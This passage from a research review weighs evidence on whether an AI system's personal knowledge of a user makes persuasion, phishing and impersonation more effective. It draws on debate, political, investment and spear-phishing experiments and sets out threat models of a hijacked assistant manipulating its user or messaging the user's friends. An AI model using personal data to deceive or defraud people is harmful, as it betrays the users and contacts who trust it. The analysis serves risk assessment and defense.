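| Added harm per person reached | $0.50 | $50,000 |

A gain of one percentage point produces the same expected harm in both cases, but it gives the attackers very different incentives. If studying each user costs a dollar, the mass attacker loses money by doing it, while the other attacker could spend weeks reading one person's mail and still expect to profit. The $50,000 is an average over many such attempts. Each attempt either takes the $5 million or fails, and 97 in 100 fail even with the personal knowledge.

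An average can also obscure a large effect on a few people. A one-point gain could mean that everyone becomes slightly easier to fool, or that 95 people in 100 are unaffected and the other five become 20 points easier to fool. An attacker who could tell in advance that the wealthy target was one of those five would add $1 million of expected harm. Skeptics would reasonably reply that nobody has shown that attackers can identify such people in advance.

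Repeated attempts also widen the gap. If the assistant could make 30 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 45 percent without personal knowledge and about 60 percent with it. The assumption of independence favors the attacker, because a user who catches the assistant in one lie will probably stop believing it.

Small gains can also matter in mass attacks when the attacker gets the personal knowledge for free. A plugin that already receives its users' details can use them at almost no cost, so even an extra 50 cents per person is worth having. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* makes a similar point about elections, with a simulation in which matching political ads to personality persuaded 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. That figure is based on people's ratings of how persuasive the ads were, which are an indirect measure of how people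 would vote and an even less direct measure of whether they would send money.

### Where the two views part

Both sides could accept the formula and the arithmetic and still disagree about whether a persuader who knows what someone dreads can change that person's actions, given that knowing people's age and party barely helps to change their opinions. Skeptics expect the effects to stay small as the data become more intimate. Their opponents think most experiments have tested the wrong data and the wrong kind of influence, since a political argument is not much like a message from one's accountant.

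They also disagree about how much an attacker can achieve without private knowledge of the user. That depends on how well a lure built from public facts works, how often an assistant can act without asking its user, and how carefully users check what it asks them to approve. If most people accept whatever a familiar assistant tells them, an attacker has little reason to study them.

Finally, they may have different victims in mind. Someone trying to protect a hundred million ordinary users can reasonably ignore a gain of half a percentage point if other defenses would prevent more harm. But an adviser to a finance director, or to a person with a violent former partner, has to consider what an attacker could do with everything that person's assistant knows.

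## Does knowing the person make AI more persuasive?

In a fair test of what personal knowledge adds, the same model tries to persuade two randomly chosen groups of people but has personal information about only one of them. Few experiments on AI persuasion do this. Others compare an AI that tailors its arguments with a human debater, with no message at all, or with a message written for the opposite kind of person. In those comparisons, effects that seem to come from personal knowledge can have other causes.

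### Six facts and a ten-minute debate

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, arranged 600 online debates for 900 people. They randomly assigned each participant a proposition, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and a side to argue. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the human opponents and half of the GPT-4 opponents were given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use this information to argue more convincingly. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate, and the researchers counted a move toward the opponent's side as persuasion.

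Debating GPT-4 with the six facts, rather than a human with no personal facts, raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2 percent. The 95 percent interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 26.0 to 160.7 percent. A percentage rise in odds is larger than the matching percentage rise in probability. If 40 percent of the people who debated a human finished above a given point on the agreement scale, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Raising them by 81.2 percent gives 1.21, which corresponds to 55 percent of people.

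The paper's other headline figure, 64.4 percent, expresses the same result differently. If one person who debated GPT-4 with the personal facts is paired with one who debated a human without them, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent 64.4 percent of the time, excluding ties (1.812 divided by 2.812). A figure of 50 percent would mean no difference. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64.4 percent of the people it debated.

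Neither figure isolates the value of the six facts, because the two opponents differed in more than whether they had them. Comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them does isolate it. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference between the two (P = 0.04), but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that this was a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7 percent rise in odds, with an interval from −2.9 to 127.6 percent and P = 0.07, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. They now say they "cannot conclusively establish from this comparison alone" that personalization gave GPT-4 an extra advantage.

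This leaves the question open, since the corrected data fit anything from a slight disadvantage to a doubling of the odds. The experiment had only 150 debates in each of the two AI groups, too few for a more precise estimate. Three other findings give reason to doubt that the true effect is as large as the central estimate. Human debaters who received the same six facts did no better than those without them. Salvi and colleagues also found little difference in wording, including length, tone and use of analytical language, between the arguments GPT-4 wrote with the facts and those it wrote without them. And GPT-4's advantage over humans was clear only on topics where people's opinions were weak or moderate.

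### Larger experiments on political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* has far more data, from three experiments with more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues had UK adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with having no persuasive conversation, talking to a model that had no personal information moved people about 8.5 points further toward the model's position.

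The researchers tried three ways of adding personal information. The simplest was to give the model the participant's initial opinion and a written explanation of it. The second was to train models on earlier conversations, along with those opinions and nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party. The third was to train a separate model that used all this information to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the 8.5 points. No single method added more than one point in any of the experiments.

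Other changes to the models mattered more than personalization, as the table shows. Post-training means further training after a model has learned from its large initial collection of text. Here it meant having a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies.

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open-source models | 2.32 |
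| Post-training for persuasion, models that large developers had already refined | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |

In models that developers had already refined, further post-training therefore increased persuasiveness only slightly more than personalization did. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their developer's post-training were 3.5 points apart. An attacker may gain more from choosing the right model than from knowing the victim's age, party and opinions.

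The success of the instruction to use facts and evidence is the most useful result for understanding how these models persuade. Under that instruction, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Some techniques that depend more on the individual, such as appealing to a person's moral values or drawing out their experiences, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

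Changes that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, and PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that GPT-4 began to fabricate information when told to win at all costs. A fraudster would not mind the inaccuracy. Anyone can fill a message with invented facts without knowing the reader, which helps the skeptics' case. In private matters, though, the facts that persuade are often personal, such as the details of a hotel booking.

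*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result with a simpler design. In two experiments, with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on how schools handle political topics. Some people read a single generic message. Others read a message tailored to their answers to questions about age, religion, income, occupation, home city, politics and more, which GPT-4 was instructed not to mention openly. Other participants had one of two kinds of conversation with GPT-4, and control groups saw no persuasive material.

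The researchers had predicted that tailored messages would beat generic ones and that conversations would beat both. Instead, most approaches moved opinions by similar amounts, around 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and tailoring brought no clear benefit. The experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they cannot rule out a gain as small as 0.43 points. But the results make it unlikely that a dozen ordinary facts about a person would make a competent political message much stronger.

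Adding a control group can also change how an earlier result is interpreted. Yazan and colleagues give the example of *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, chatbots adapted their arguments to participants' stated political preferences, and a later analysis ranked personalization as the chatbots' most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included people who received untailored answers, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Perhaps the chatbots had tailored their answers most for people who talked most about themselves, and those people were easier to persuade anyway. Yazan and colleagues make a related point about an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in which conversations with AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Every conversation was personalized,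 so the experiment could not show whether personalization helped.

Earlier experiments that favored tailoring often compared a matching message with a mismatched one. In a study by Matz and colleagues, people found AI-written political appeals more persuasive when the appeals fitted their ideology, and were willing to give slightly more to the politician. The difference was about $2 out of a possible $100 for each standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) in liberalism. But the study compared liberal messages with conservative ones. A conservative appeal might put liberals off, in which case part of the apparent benefit of tailoring would come from the mismatched message doing harm. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also compared ads that matched people's personalities with ads that did not. Neither comparison measures how persuasive a good neutral message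 would have been.

### Five days of relationship advice

All of these experiments were short, and most concerned politics. *Tailored to you*, by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), was closer to how people use a personal assistant. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, on topics such as setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships.

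Every participant first completed a long survey about their personality, circumstances, hobbies and major life events. One group's chatbot received a summary of these answers each day. Another group's chatbot had no survey data but received a growing summary of earlier conversations, much as a product with memory would. The control group's chatbot started each day with no information about the participant.

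People in both personalized groups noticed the personalization, but it didn't affect how close they felt to the chatbot or how competent and useful they found it. All three ratings rose over the five days in every group, including the one whose chatbot remembered nothing. After the fifth day, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. In this setting at least, people warmed to the chatbot by using it, whether or not it was personalized. This supports the skeptics, who think the danger comes from the assistant's position.

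Personalization had mixed effects on people's willingness to follow the chatbot's advice. After the first conversation, both personalized groups were less willing to follow it than the control group, by a moderate 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the survey group. The chatbot's knowledge of users cannot fully explain this, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Its instructions to personalize answers may have changed its manner in a way people disliked. The survey group's willingness then rose faster than the control group's and largely caught up.

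At the end of the study, participants had to propose unusual uses for a household object and could accept suggestions from the AI, some of which were impossible. They believed that part of their bonus depended on proposing plausible uses. Personalization did not lead people to accept more impossible suggestions. However, the memory group accepted on average about half a plausible suggestion more than the control group, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. This result was exploratory, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct it for the number of outcomes they examined, so it may be chance. If the effect is real, it could matter for fraud, because a fraudster's suggestions would also be plausible.

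Memory may also have led people to reveal more. The number of personal disclosures in participants' messages rose in all groups, but it rose faster in the memory group. Those participants did not report having revealed more. Over the whole study, the average count was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Even a small effect could matter over a long period, because each disclosure gives an attacker more information to use in a later deception.

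The mostly negative findings have limits. The study was designed to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. More importantly, the chatbot acted as a helper, with no position to defend and nothing to gain if participants followed its advice. The study therefore measured whether personal knowledge makes people more receptive in general. A persuader with a goal could use only the memory that helps most.

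### A flood barrier and three stocks

Two other experiments from 2026 did give the assistant a position to defend, and they reached opposite results. Both used GPT-5.4, and in both the assistant openly referred to facts about the participant while the underlying arguments stayed the same for everyone.

Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people in the UK to judge a plan for a flood barrier in an invented city. They first read an assessment by experts, who recommended setting aside money for the project's risks. Participants then decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Next, an assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants answered both questions again.

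For half of the participants, the assistant said it would use their background to explain things, then added comparisons and terms from their job, studies or hobbies. The researchers separately varied whether the assistant was warm, with greetings, praise and emojis, or neutral. The neutral assistant without tailoring reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding only tailoring or only warmth weakened this effect by about 7 points, but an assistant with both was roughly as persuasive as one with neither.

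The assistant's style hardly affected people's decisions. Of the people who had first approved the budget, between 54 and 60 percent in each group rejected it after talking to the assistant. That is a large change for a plain chatbot to cause against a panel of experts, even if the city was fictional and the participants had no stake in the outcome.

The open announcement may have made people suspicious, since it told them that the assistant was adapting its argument to them. Another possible explanation is the added text. The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the added comparisons contained no information about the budget. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the penalties for tailoring and for warmth were no longer significant. That adjustment cannot show which explanation is right, because longer answers were part of the tailoring in this experiment.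 It does suggest that an irrelevant analogy can waste a reader's attention even if it doesn't make the reader suspicious.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested persuasion on a choice where personal circumstances are relevant. The researchers asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and were chosen so that any order was defensible. An assistant then argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, regardless of the participant's preference. Afterwards, participants could keep or change their own ranking.

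The researchers varied two kinds of personalization separately. With style personalization, the assistant matched its way of talking to the participant's personality, for example by using more exclamation marks with extraverts. With context personalization, it received facts such as age group, occupation, income, household and location, along with a profile of the participant's values, and connected every reply to at least one fact about the person's life. For example, it might tell someone who valued security why one company suited a cautious investor. Every assistant, including those in the comparison groups, saw the person's first ranking and the reasons for it, so the experiment measured what personal background added when the assistant already knew what the person thought about the question.

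With context personalization, 59.2 percent of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent without it. They also moved closer to the assistant's ranking, by an average of 1.48 instead of 0.98 on a distance measure that ran up to 4. Style personalization had no reliable effect. The difference of 24 percentage points somewhat overstates the assistant's success, because not all of the additional changes brought people closer to its ranking. Participants' stated likelihood of investing in each company moved toward the assistant's view by almost exactly the same amount with and without context personalization, so some people may have changed their ranking without becoming more willing to invest accordingly.

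Participants whose assistant used information about them knew it was doing so and reported feeling more influenced by it. Yet they did not rate it as more correct, intelligent or trustworthy than the other participants did. This suggests that a compromised assistant could use personal knowledge to change a user's choice without raising the user's trust. A company that checked only its users' satisfaction or trust would miss the change.

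### Why the results differ

The experiments of 2026 cast some doubt on the obvious explanation, which follows from Teeny and Matz's objection, that most of the political experiments used the wrong data. Hackenburg and Margetts had suggested that their own finding of no benefit from microtargeting might be a "lower bound" for what language models can do, but more intimate data did not reliably produce larger effects in 2026. In the relationship study, a chatbot that received a survey covering personality and major life events was no more influential. The stock experiment found its large effect with mostly ordinary data, such as income and household, plus a short questionnaire on values.

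Whether the information bears on the decision seems to matter more. A person's hobbies are irrelevant to a flood budget, but their age and income are good reasons to prefer one investment to another. An honest financial adviser would ask about them too. If this is right, a hijacked assistant gains little from knowing its user's deepest secret unless the secret is relevant to what the attacker wants. For promoting a false investment, knowing when the user hopes to retire could be more useful than years of conversations about their loneliness. Two experiments with different tasks are weak evidence for this explanation, but it fits them better than the idea that intimacy itself makes the difference.

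It could also explain why tailoring seems to help less with political opinions than with some private decisions. An argument about immigration can be as strong for a nurse as for an accountant, and most people have heard it before. Private decisions depend on facts that differ from one person to the next. A persuader who knows those facts can choose which true considerations to stress, or invent a false one that fits. Most of what hijackers want, such as a payment or a password, depends on a private decision. That is a reason not to apply the figure of 0.43 points directly to fraud, although nobody has measured the effect for fraud.

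Whether the tailoring is open or hidden probably explains less of the difference in results than it first appears to. The flood experiment announced its tailoring and had poor results, but the stock experiment also made its tailoring obvious and found a large effect. Argyle and colleagues hid theirs and found no clear benefit. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which pop-up warnings accompanied political ads matched to people's personalities. The ads kept their advantage. People evidently can respond to a message even when they know it is aimed at them. A hijacked assistant might not need to hide its knowledge, because users expect it to remember them. A remark that would be alarming from an unfamiliar chatbot could seem ordinary from an assistant that has handled someone's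 calendar for two years.

Time is the hardest difference to assess. Most of the experiments lasted minutes, and the longest lasted five days. Some evidence suggests that brief conversations have lasting effects. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect on their opinions remained. But that follow-up covered a single topic, and it does not show what happens when an assistant can try one approach, see it fail and try another a month later.

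A system called MERIT gives some idea of how such an assistant might work. Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built it to sell motor insurance to the same customers at each annual renewal. Besides facts about each customer, its memory records which sales approaches worked on that person, when they made concessions and how their trust changed. A second store holds explanations of why successful replies worked, and the system draws on both when it writes its next reply. It outperformed systems with more ordinary memories and scored 4.10 and 4.74 out of 5 for persuasive appeal with two underlying models.

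But no real person had to decide whether to buy anything in MERIT. The 60 customers and their histories from 2015 to 2025 were invented, and language models wrote most of the conversations. Simulated customers may respond to tailored appeals because the models behind them have learned that people are supposed to. MERIT is therefore good evidence that developers can build a memory designed for persuasion, but it provides almost no evidence of how well that memory would work on real people. In the relationship study, real people talked to a chatbot with an ordinary memory, and there were only small differences after five days.

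### An experiment that would come closer

None of these tests used years of an assistant's memories about a real person for a hostile purpose. No ethics board would let researchers hijack people's assistants and try to steal their savings, but researchers could run more realistic tests without hurting anyone.

Researchers could recruit people who have used an assistant with memory for at least a year. They would tell participants that at some point in the next two months the assistant will try to influence a few of their minor choices and may mislead them about its reasons. Participants would agree to this without knowing when it will happen, and could first delete any memory they wanted to keep out of the study. They could stop at any time, and the researchers would tell them afterwards exactly what the assistant had done.

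The choices should be harmless whichever way they go. The assistant might ask which of two equally reputable charities should receive $20 of the researchers' money, or which of two similar gifts the participant would like. A random draw would decide which option it favors, so that people's existing tastes would balance out across the study. Another draw would decide what the assistant may use to make its case:

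- no personal information beyond the current request
- public facts, such as the person's name, job and employer
- everything in its memory

All participants would keep the assistant they know, with the same model, the same instruction to persuade, and answers of about the same length. The difference between the second and third groups would then roughly measure the effect in dispute, which is how much private knowledge helps an attacker who already has the assistant's position and the public facts. The researchers should record real choices instead of ratings, and whether people looked anything up before choosing. The software could run inside each participant's account and return only these outcomes, so nobody on the research team would read anyone's memories.

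The study would have to be large. If half of the people in the second group chose the favored option, an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 55 percent in the third would take about 1,600 people per group. Detecting a rise of one percentage point would take about 39,000 per group, though fewer if each person made several choices. Only a company with a widely used assistant could easily run the larger version, and it might not like the result.

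Asking for consent would also distort the results somewhat. People who expect a trick are likely to be more careful, so the assistant would probably persuade fewer of them in every group. An ethics board would also presumably bar the assistant from using memories of illness, debt and grief, which worry people most. If the assistant were still clearly more persuasive with the remaining memories, that would be strong evidence that private knowledge is dangerous. Even if it weren't, people could still reasonably fear what an attacker might do with the excluded memories.

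## Does personal knowledge make phishing and impersonation more effective?

Researchers can test whether a deception works without stealing from anyone. They send people phishing emails that link to a harmless page and calculate the click rate, which is the share of people who follow the link. The click rate is a measure of what people did instead of how they rated an argument, and researchers can collect it from thousands of people at once.

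The attackers in these experiments were mostly outsiders who knew only what they could find online. The results show how much public facts can make a stranger's message more effective, which provides a baseline for judging what private data adds. Some of the experiments are also relevant to a hijacked assistant's other victims, the friends and colleagues who get mail in the user's name.

### Phishing the staff of a German university

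In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested automated spear phishing as part of regular security training at the Technical University of Braunschweig. They started with only the email addresses of 7,741 employees and found information on 4,010 of them by searching the web for each address. For most of those 4,010, small open-source language models extracted information about the person from the top five web pages, condensed it into a profile, chose a suitable invented sender, such as a conference organizer, and wrote the email.

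These emails had a click rate of 10.0 percent. Other employees got one of two generic messages. A survey invitation written by GPT-4o had a click rate of 3.7 percent, and a password warning based on the university's earlier training emails had a rate of 4.1 percent. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote 100 personalized emails by hand, spending five minutes reading about each target and two minutes writing. Of the 99 that arrived, 24 led to a click, or 24.2 percent.

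The automated emails cost about 3 cents each, mostly for renting a graphics processor. The 100 handwritten ones took nearly 12 hours. At a wage of $20 an hour, a click on a handwritten email would have cost an attacker about $10, compared with 30 cents for a click on an automated one.

Czybik and colleagues presented the study in August 2026 with the conclusion that AI personalization "almost triples" the click rate.

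### Comparing the same kind of people

The near-tripling comes from comparing different groups of people. Employees without public information could get only generic mail, and they made up 86 percent of those who got it. The researchers also sent generic mail to 600 randomly chosen employees who did have public information, which allows a much fairer comparison. The table gives click rates as shares of emails delivered, so the overall rate for personalized AI mail is 10.4 percent instead of the headline 10.0 percent, which also counts emails that never arrived.

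| Public information found | Personalized AI mail | Generic AI mail | Generic human-written mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not sent | 3.2% (47 of 1,471) | 4.0% (65 of 1,635) |
| Short profile | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 7.6% (7 of 92) | 3.3% (3 of 91) |
| Medium profile | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 7.2% (6 of 83) | 6.1% (6 of 98) |
| Long profile | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.6% (5 of 89) | 5.3% (5 of 94) |
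| All with a profile | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 6.8% (18 of 264) | 4.9% (14 of 283) |

Among people with a profile, the click rate for personalized AI emails was about one and a half times that for generic AI emails. The gain was 3.6 percentage points, a little over half of what the headline figures suggest. It falls just short of statistical significance on the kind of test that Czybik and colleagues use (P = 0.06), because only 18 people in the comparison group clicked. The gain over the human-written generic email was 5.4 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.003).

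Much of the rest of the headline gap comes from differences between the recipients. People without public information about them clicked on the same AI-written survey invitation less than half as often as people with it. This may be because fewer of them saw the email, rather than because they were harder to fool. More than a fifth of the invitations sent to them never arrived, so the list probably contained many old accounts, and some of the accounts that still worked may have had no regular reader.

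Even the fairer comparison doesn't isolate the value of personal knowledge, because the emails differed in other ways. The personalized ones were mostly about conferences, collaborations and seminars, and came from invented people in those fields. A conference invitation might attract more clicks than a staff survey even if it contained nothing about the reader. The two kinds of email also came from different models. Sending the same invitation with and without personal details would have made the result much easier to interpret.

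Skeptics will find the results of the handwritten emails harder to dismiss. The researcher had the same public information as the models and used the same invented senders, but did more than twice as well, apparently by writing better emails from the same few facts. With only 99 emails, the true rate could plausibly be from 17 to 34 percent, but even 17 percent is well above what the models achieved.

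Czybik and colleagues treat the result for handwritten messages as an upper bound on what better models might achieve. That seems too cautious, because the researcher had seven minutes per person, and a current model could read far more than five web pages about someone at little cost.

### Why longer profiles did not help

The employees about whom the web search found the most information clicked on personalized mail only about half as often as the others, and personalization gained just 0.7 points over generic AI mail. This matters because an attacker who hijacks an assistant gets far more information than a web search provides.

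Czybik and colleagues think the models used the extra information badly. They compared the words in each profile with the words in its sources, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same mix of words. At the 60th percentile, the score was 0.40 for short profiles, 0.28 for medium ones and 0.20 for long ones. With more material, the models paraphrased more and risked dropping important details or speculating. Emails based on long profiles also stuck less closely to the profile's main topics. The researchers think this made the personalization vaguer and less convincing.

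These measurements fit the explanation only loosely. The overlap fell more between short and medium profiles than between medium and long ones, but the click rate fell only for long ones. The typical email reused 17 percent of the words in a long profile, compared with 18 percent for short and medium profiles. Since long profiles contain more words, their emails probably reused more words in total.

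The recipients may also have differed. Many of the employees with the longest profiles were probably professors and other established researchers, who get plenty of invitations from strangers and have learned to ignore them. They don't seem to have been much more careful in general, since they clicked on 10 of 183 generic emails (5.5 percent), compared with 6.0 percent for the other people with profiles. But the generic emails were about a survey and a password, which professors have no special reason to distrust.

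If the models were the problem, newer ones will do better. In a small trial, Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT already produced better profiles than their local models. If the recipients had simply seen too many invitations, knowing more about them would not make another one more effective. In that case, an attacker would use a mailbox mainly to learn which kinds of message a person answers.

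### Why a smaller experiment found 54 percent

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher click rates. The researchers randomly divided 101 volunteers into four groups. Ordinary phishing emails had a click rate of 12 percent. The rate was 54 percent both for an email by human experts and for emails that an AI system researched, wrote and sent by itself. When people could correct the system's work before it was sent, the rate was 56 percent.

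The difference from Braunschweig is too large to be due to chance. With about 25 people in a group, a result of 54 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 35 to 71 percent, but not with 10 percent.

Recruitment probably explains much more. Heiding and colleagues recruited volunteers through flyers and mailing lists at universities and offered them a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their university and field of study and knew that the researchers would send them "targeted marketing emails" based on this information, so they had some reason to expect an email about their field and little reason to fear it. The university in Braunschweig, by contrast, had announced a phishing exercise a week before the first emails and told employees to delete anything suspicious. Heiding's volunteers also seem to have been receptive to offers of research work. One said they were looking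 for a job and had a background in biomechanics.

The AI system was better, too. It used GPT-4o to research people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the messages, both more capable than the small models used in Braunschweig. It also started with each person's university and field, so it was less likely to confuse two people with the same name. Its profiles were accurate and sufficient in 88 percent of cases.

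The ratio was so large because the control message was weak. Heiding and colleagues adapted it from real spam about a research workshop that charged a fee, and changed the wording until email filters let it through. The expert email offered a place on a research project with a well-known university and gave a deadline for applying. The difference between 12 and 54 percent therefore mostly shows the effect of writing a more convincing phishing email.

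The comparison between the expert email and the automated ones is more informative about the effect of personal knowledge. The experts sent everyone in their group the same email, changing only the name. They knew the recipients were students and researchers, and chose a project broad enough to interest most of them. The AI system wrote a different email for each person, using details such as their recent projects, but its emails did no better than the experts' email.

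That supports the skeptics, but the groups were so small that the results are compatible with an advantage of more than 25 percentage points for either approach. The comparison is even less certain because a formatting mistake made the link cover the whole end of the message in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. This difference may be chance, but the expert email might have done worse than the automated ones if every copy had been formatted correctly.

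About 40 percent of the volunteers who got AI-written emails and explained their reaction said that personalization had made them trust the message more. An expert-written email that is relevant to everyone in a group can get the same result, but the group has to be fairly uniform, because it would be hard to write one email that seems relevant to a gardener, a nurse and a retired father.

### A coworker's name and a shared project

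Attackers can often find a person's employer and job title online, but they are less likely to know which colleague the person is working with this month, and on what. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested what such details add. The researchers used a survey because sending workers false messages about their real colleagues would have been hard to justify. They asked 180 American workers for details about their jobs, had GPT-4o turn the details into phishing emails, and showed each person about eight of them. Participants knew that every message was simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each email was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

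| Information given to the model | Average rating (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The last addition, a coworker and a project, had the largest effect, which counts against the idea that each new fact adds less than the one before. The first three kinds of information describe the person, but a coworker and a project connect the person to someone else and give the sender a reason to write. Francia and colleagues compared each level only with the first, so the 6.7-point gain from the coworker and project is less certain than the 11-point difference between the first and last levels.

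How the model used the coworker also seems to have mattered. Most of the emails with the fullest information came from an invented person who mentioned the real coworker, and participants said they would open 47 percent of those. The published percentages imply that they would have opened only about 21 percent of the other 58 emails, which came from other kinds of sender, such as a department. The model chose the senders, so this isn't a fair test, but a message from a department could plausibly look odd if it showed too much knowledge of one employee's work.

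Participants' explanations show how personal details can fail to convince. About a third of their comments on personalization were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One person who didn't write lesson plans had received a request for them. Comments on the method of contact were negative even more often (58 of 62), because people expected that kind of request by phone or in a workplace chat. An outsider has to guess at such habits, but a hijacked assistant with access to someone's mail and chats could learn them, so private data may help an attacker make fewer mistakes.

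More detail also made people less likely to report the message. Among answers in which participants did not choose to open the link, the share choosing to report the message fell from 37 to 28 percent, while the share choosing to delete it rose from 14 to 20 percent. If workers behaved this way in a real office, a security team would learn about the most personalized attacks later than about crude ones.

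The differences between the four levels are more useful than the percentages, since everyone judged all four in the same setting. The percentages don't show how people would really behave. People who know that every message is fake may look for faults they would miss on a busy morning. They may also be more willing to say they would open a link when it can't hurt them.

Private data could also extend an attack to people who leave few public traces. An automated search found no public information about almost half of the employees in Braunschweig. A stranger could send these employees only generic mail, but someone who had hijacked their assistant, or a colleague's, would have plenty of private details to use in a message.

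### A week of conversation

A hijacked assistant can try to persuade its user over days of conversation, rather than in a single message like a phishing email. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance scams, in which a scammer builds trust over weeks before asking the victim to invest money. The researchers told 22 volunteers that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp every day for a week, but one of the two was an AI agent that kept daily summaries of the conversation as its memory. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

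Ten of the 22 volunteers complied with the AI's request (46 percent) and four with the human's (18 percent). They also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages. One called the AI's company "almost addictive". The AI sometimes forgot a person's name or introduced itself twice, but recovered by apologizing for being forgetful.

A difference of six people is weak evidence that AI is better at this than criminals are. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training. They promoted a puzzle game, while the AI promoted a productivity app, which people may have found more useful. The volunteers had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas many real targets never answer the first message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than handing over money.

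The experiment doesn't show how much the agent's memory contributed, because every agent had one. The agent's embarrassing memory lapses suggest that people can forgive a partner that remembers them imperfectly if it is kind and attentive. An ordinary assistant has usually earned some trust before anyone hijacks it, so the attacker could skip most of that week of building trust.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them victims of human trafficking. One said that workers had to find out each target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. Their team then decided whether the target was worth pursuing. These criminals use personal knowledge partly to avoid wasting time on people who have little money or don't trust strangers. An assistant's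 memory could already hold most of what the workers had to find out. Experiments on message wording don't measure this use of personal knowledge, because the researchers choose the recipients in advance.

### Mail that seems to come from a friend

In April 2005, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues collected the friendships that Indiana University students had made public on social networks (*Social Phishing*, 2005). They then emailed students a message that appeared to come from a friend, with a link to a page asking for their university username and password. A control group got the same message from an invented stranger with a university address. The researchers checked the passwords through the university's system without storing them.

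Of the 487 students who heard from a "friend", 72 percent entered a valid password, compared with 16 percent of the 94 who heard from a stranger. Both groups got the same message, which makes this the cleanest comparison in any of the phishing experiments. The gap of 56 percentage points is about three times the largest one in Braunschweig, where handwritten emails beat generic ones by 17 to 19 points among people with public information. The web address was clearly not the university's, but some students kept coming back to enter their passwords again after seeing a fake notice that the server was busy.

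In another part of the experiment, the researchers meant to send some students a message that a friend appeared to be forwarding from a group. A coding error sent it to the wrong people, addressed to someone else, and made it seem to have originated with the recipient. Of the 260 students who got this email, 53 percent still entered their passwords.

These students were 18 to 24 years old, and the researchers chose them because so much information about them was public. Phishing was also less familiar in 2005, so today's rates would probably be lower. But people most likely still trust their friends more than strangers.

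Both sides can cite this result. The attacker needed personal knowledge, but only of who the victim's friends were. The email contained no shared memories or private worries. An address book would have been enough, and an attacker who controls the friend's assistant can also send the message from the friend's real account. The address is then genuine and any reply goes to the attacker, which removes one of the clues that might have exposed the forgery in 2005.

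Czybik and colleagues summarize a study of phishing from inside a university, with about 9,000 recipients, in which AI-written messages were as effective as those by human writers. This shows that a hijacker would not need a skilled writer, but not how much the inside sender contributed, because the study compared writers rather than senders.

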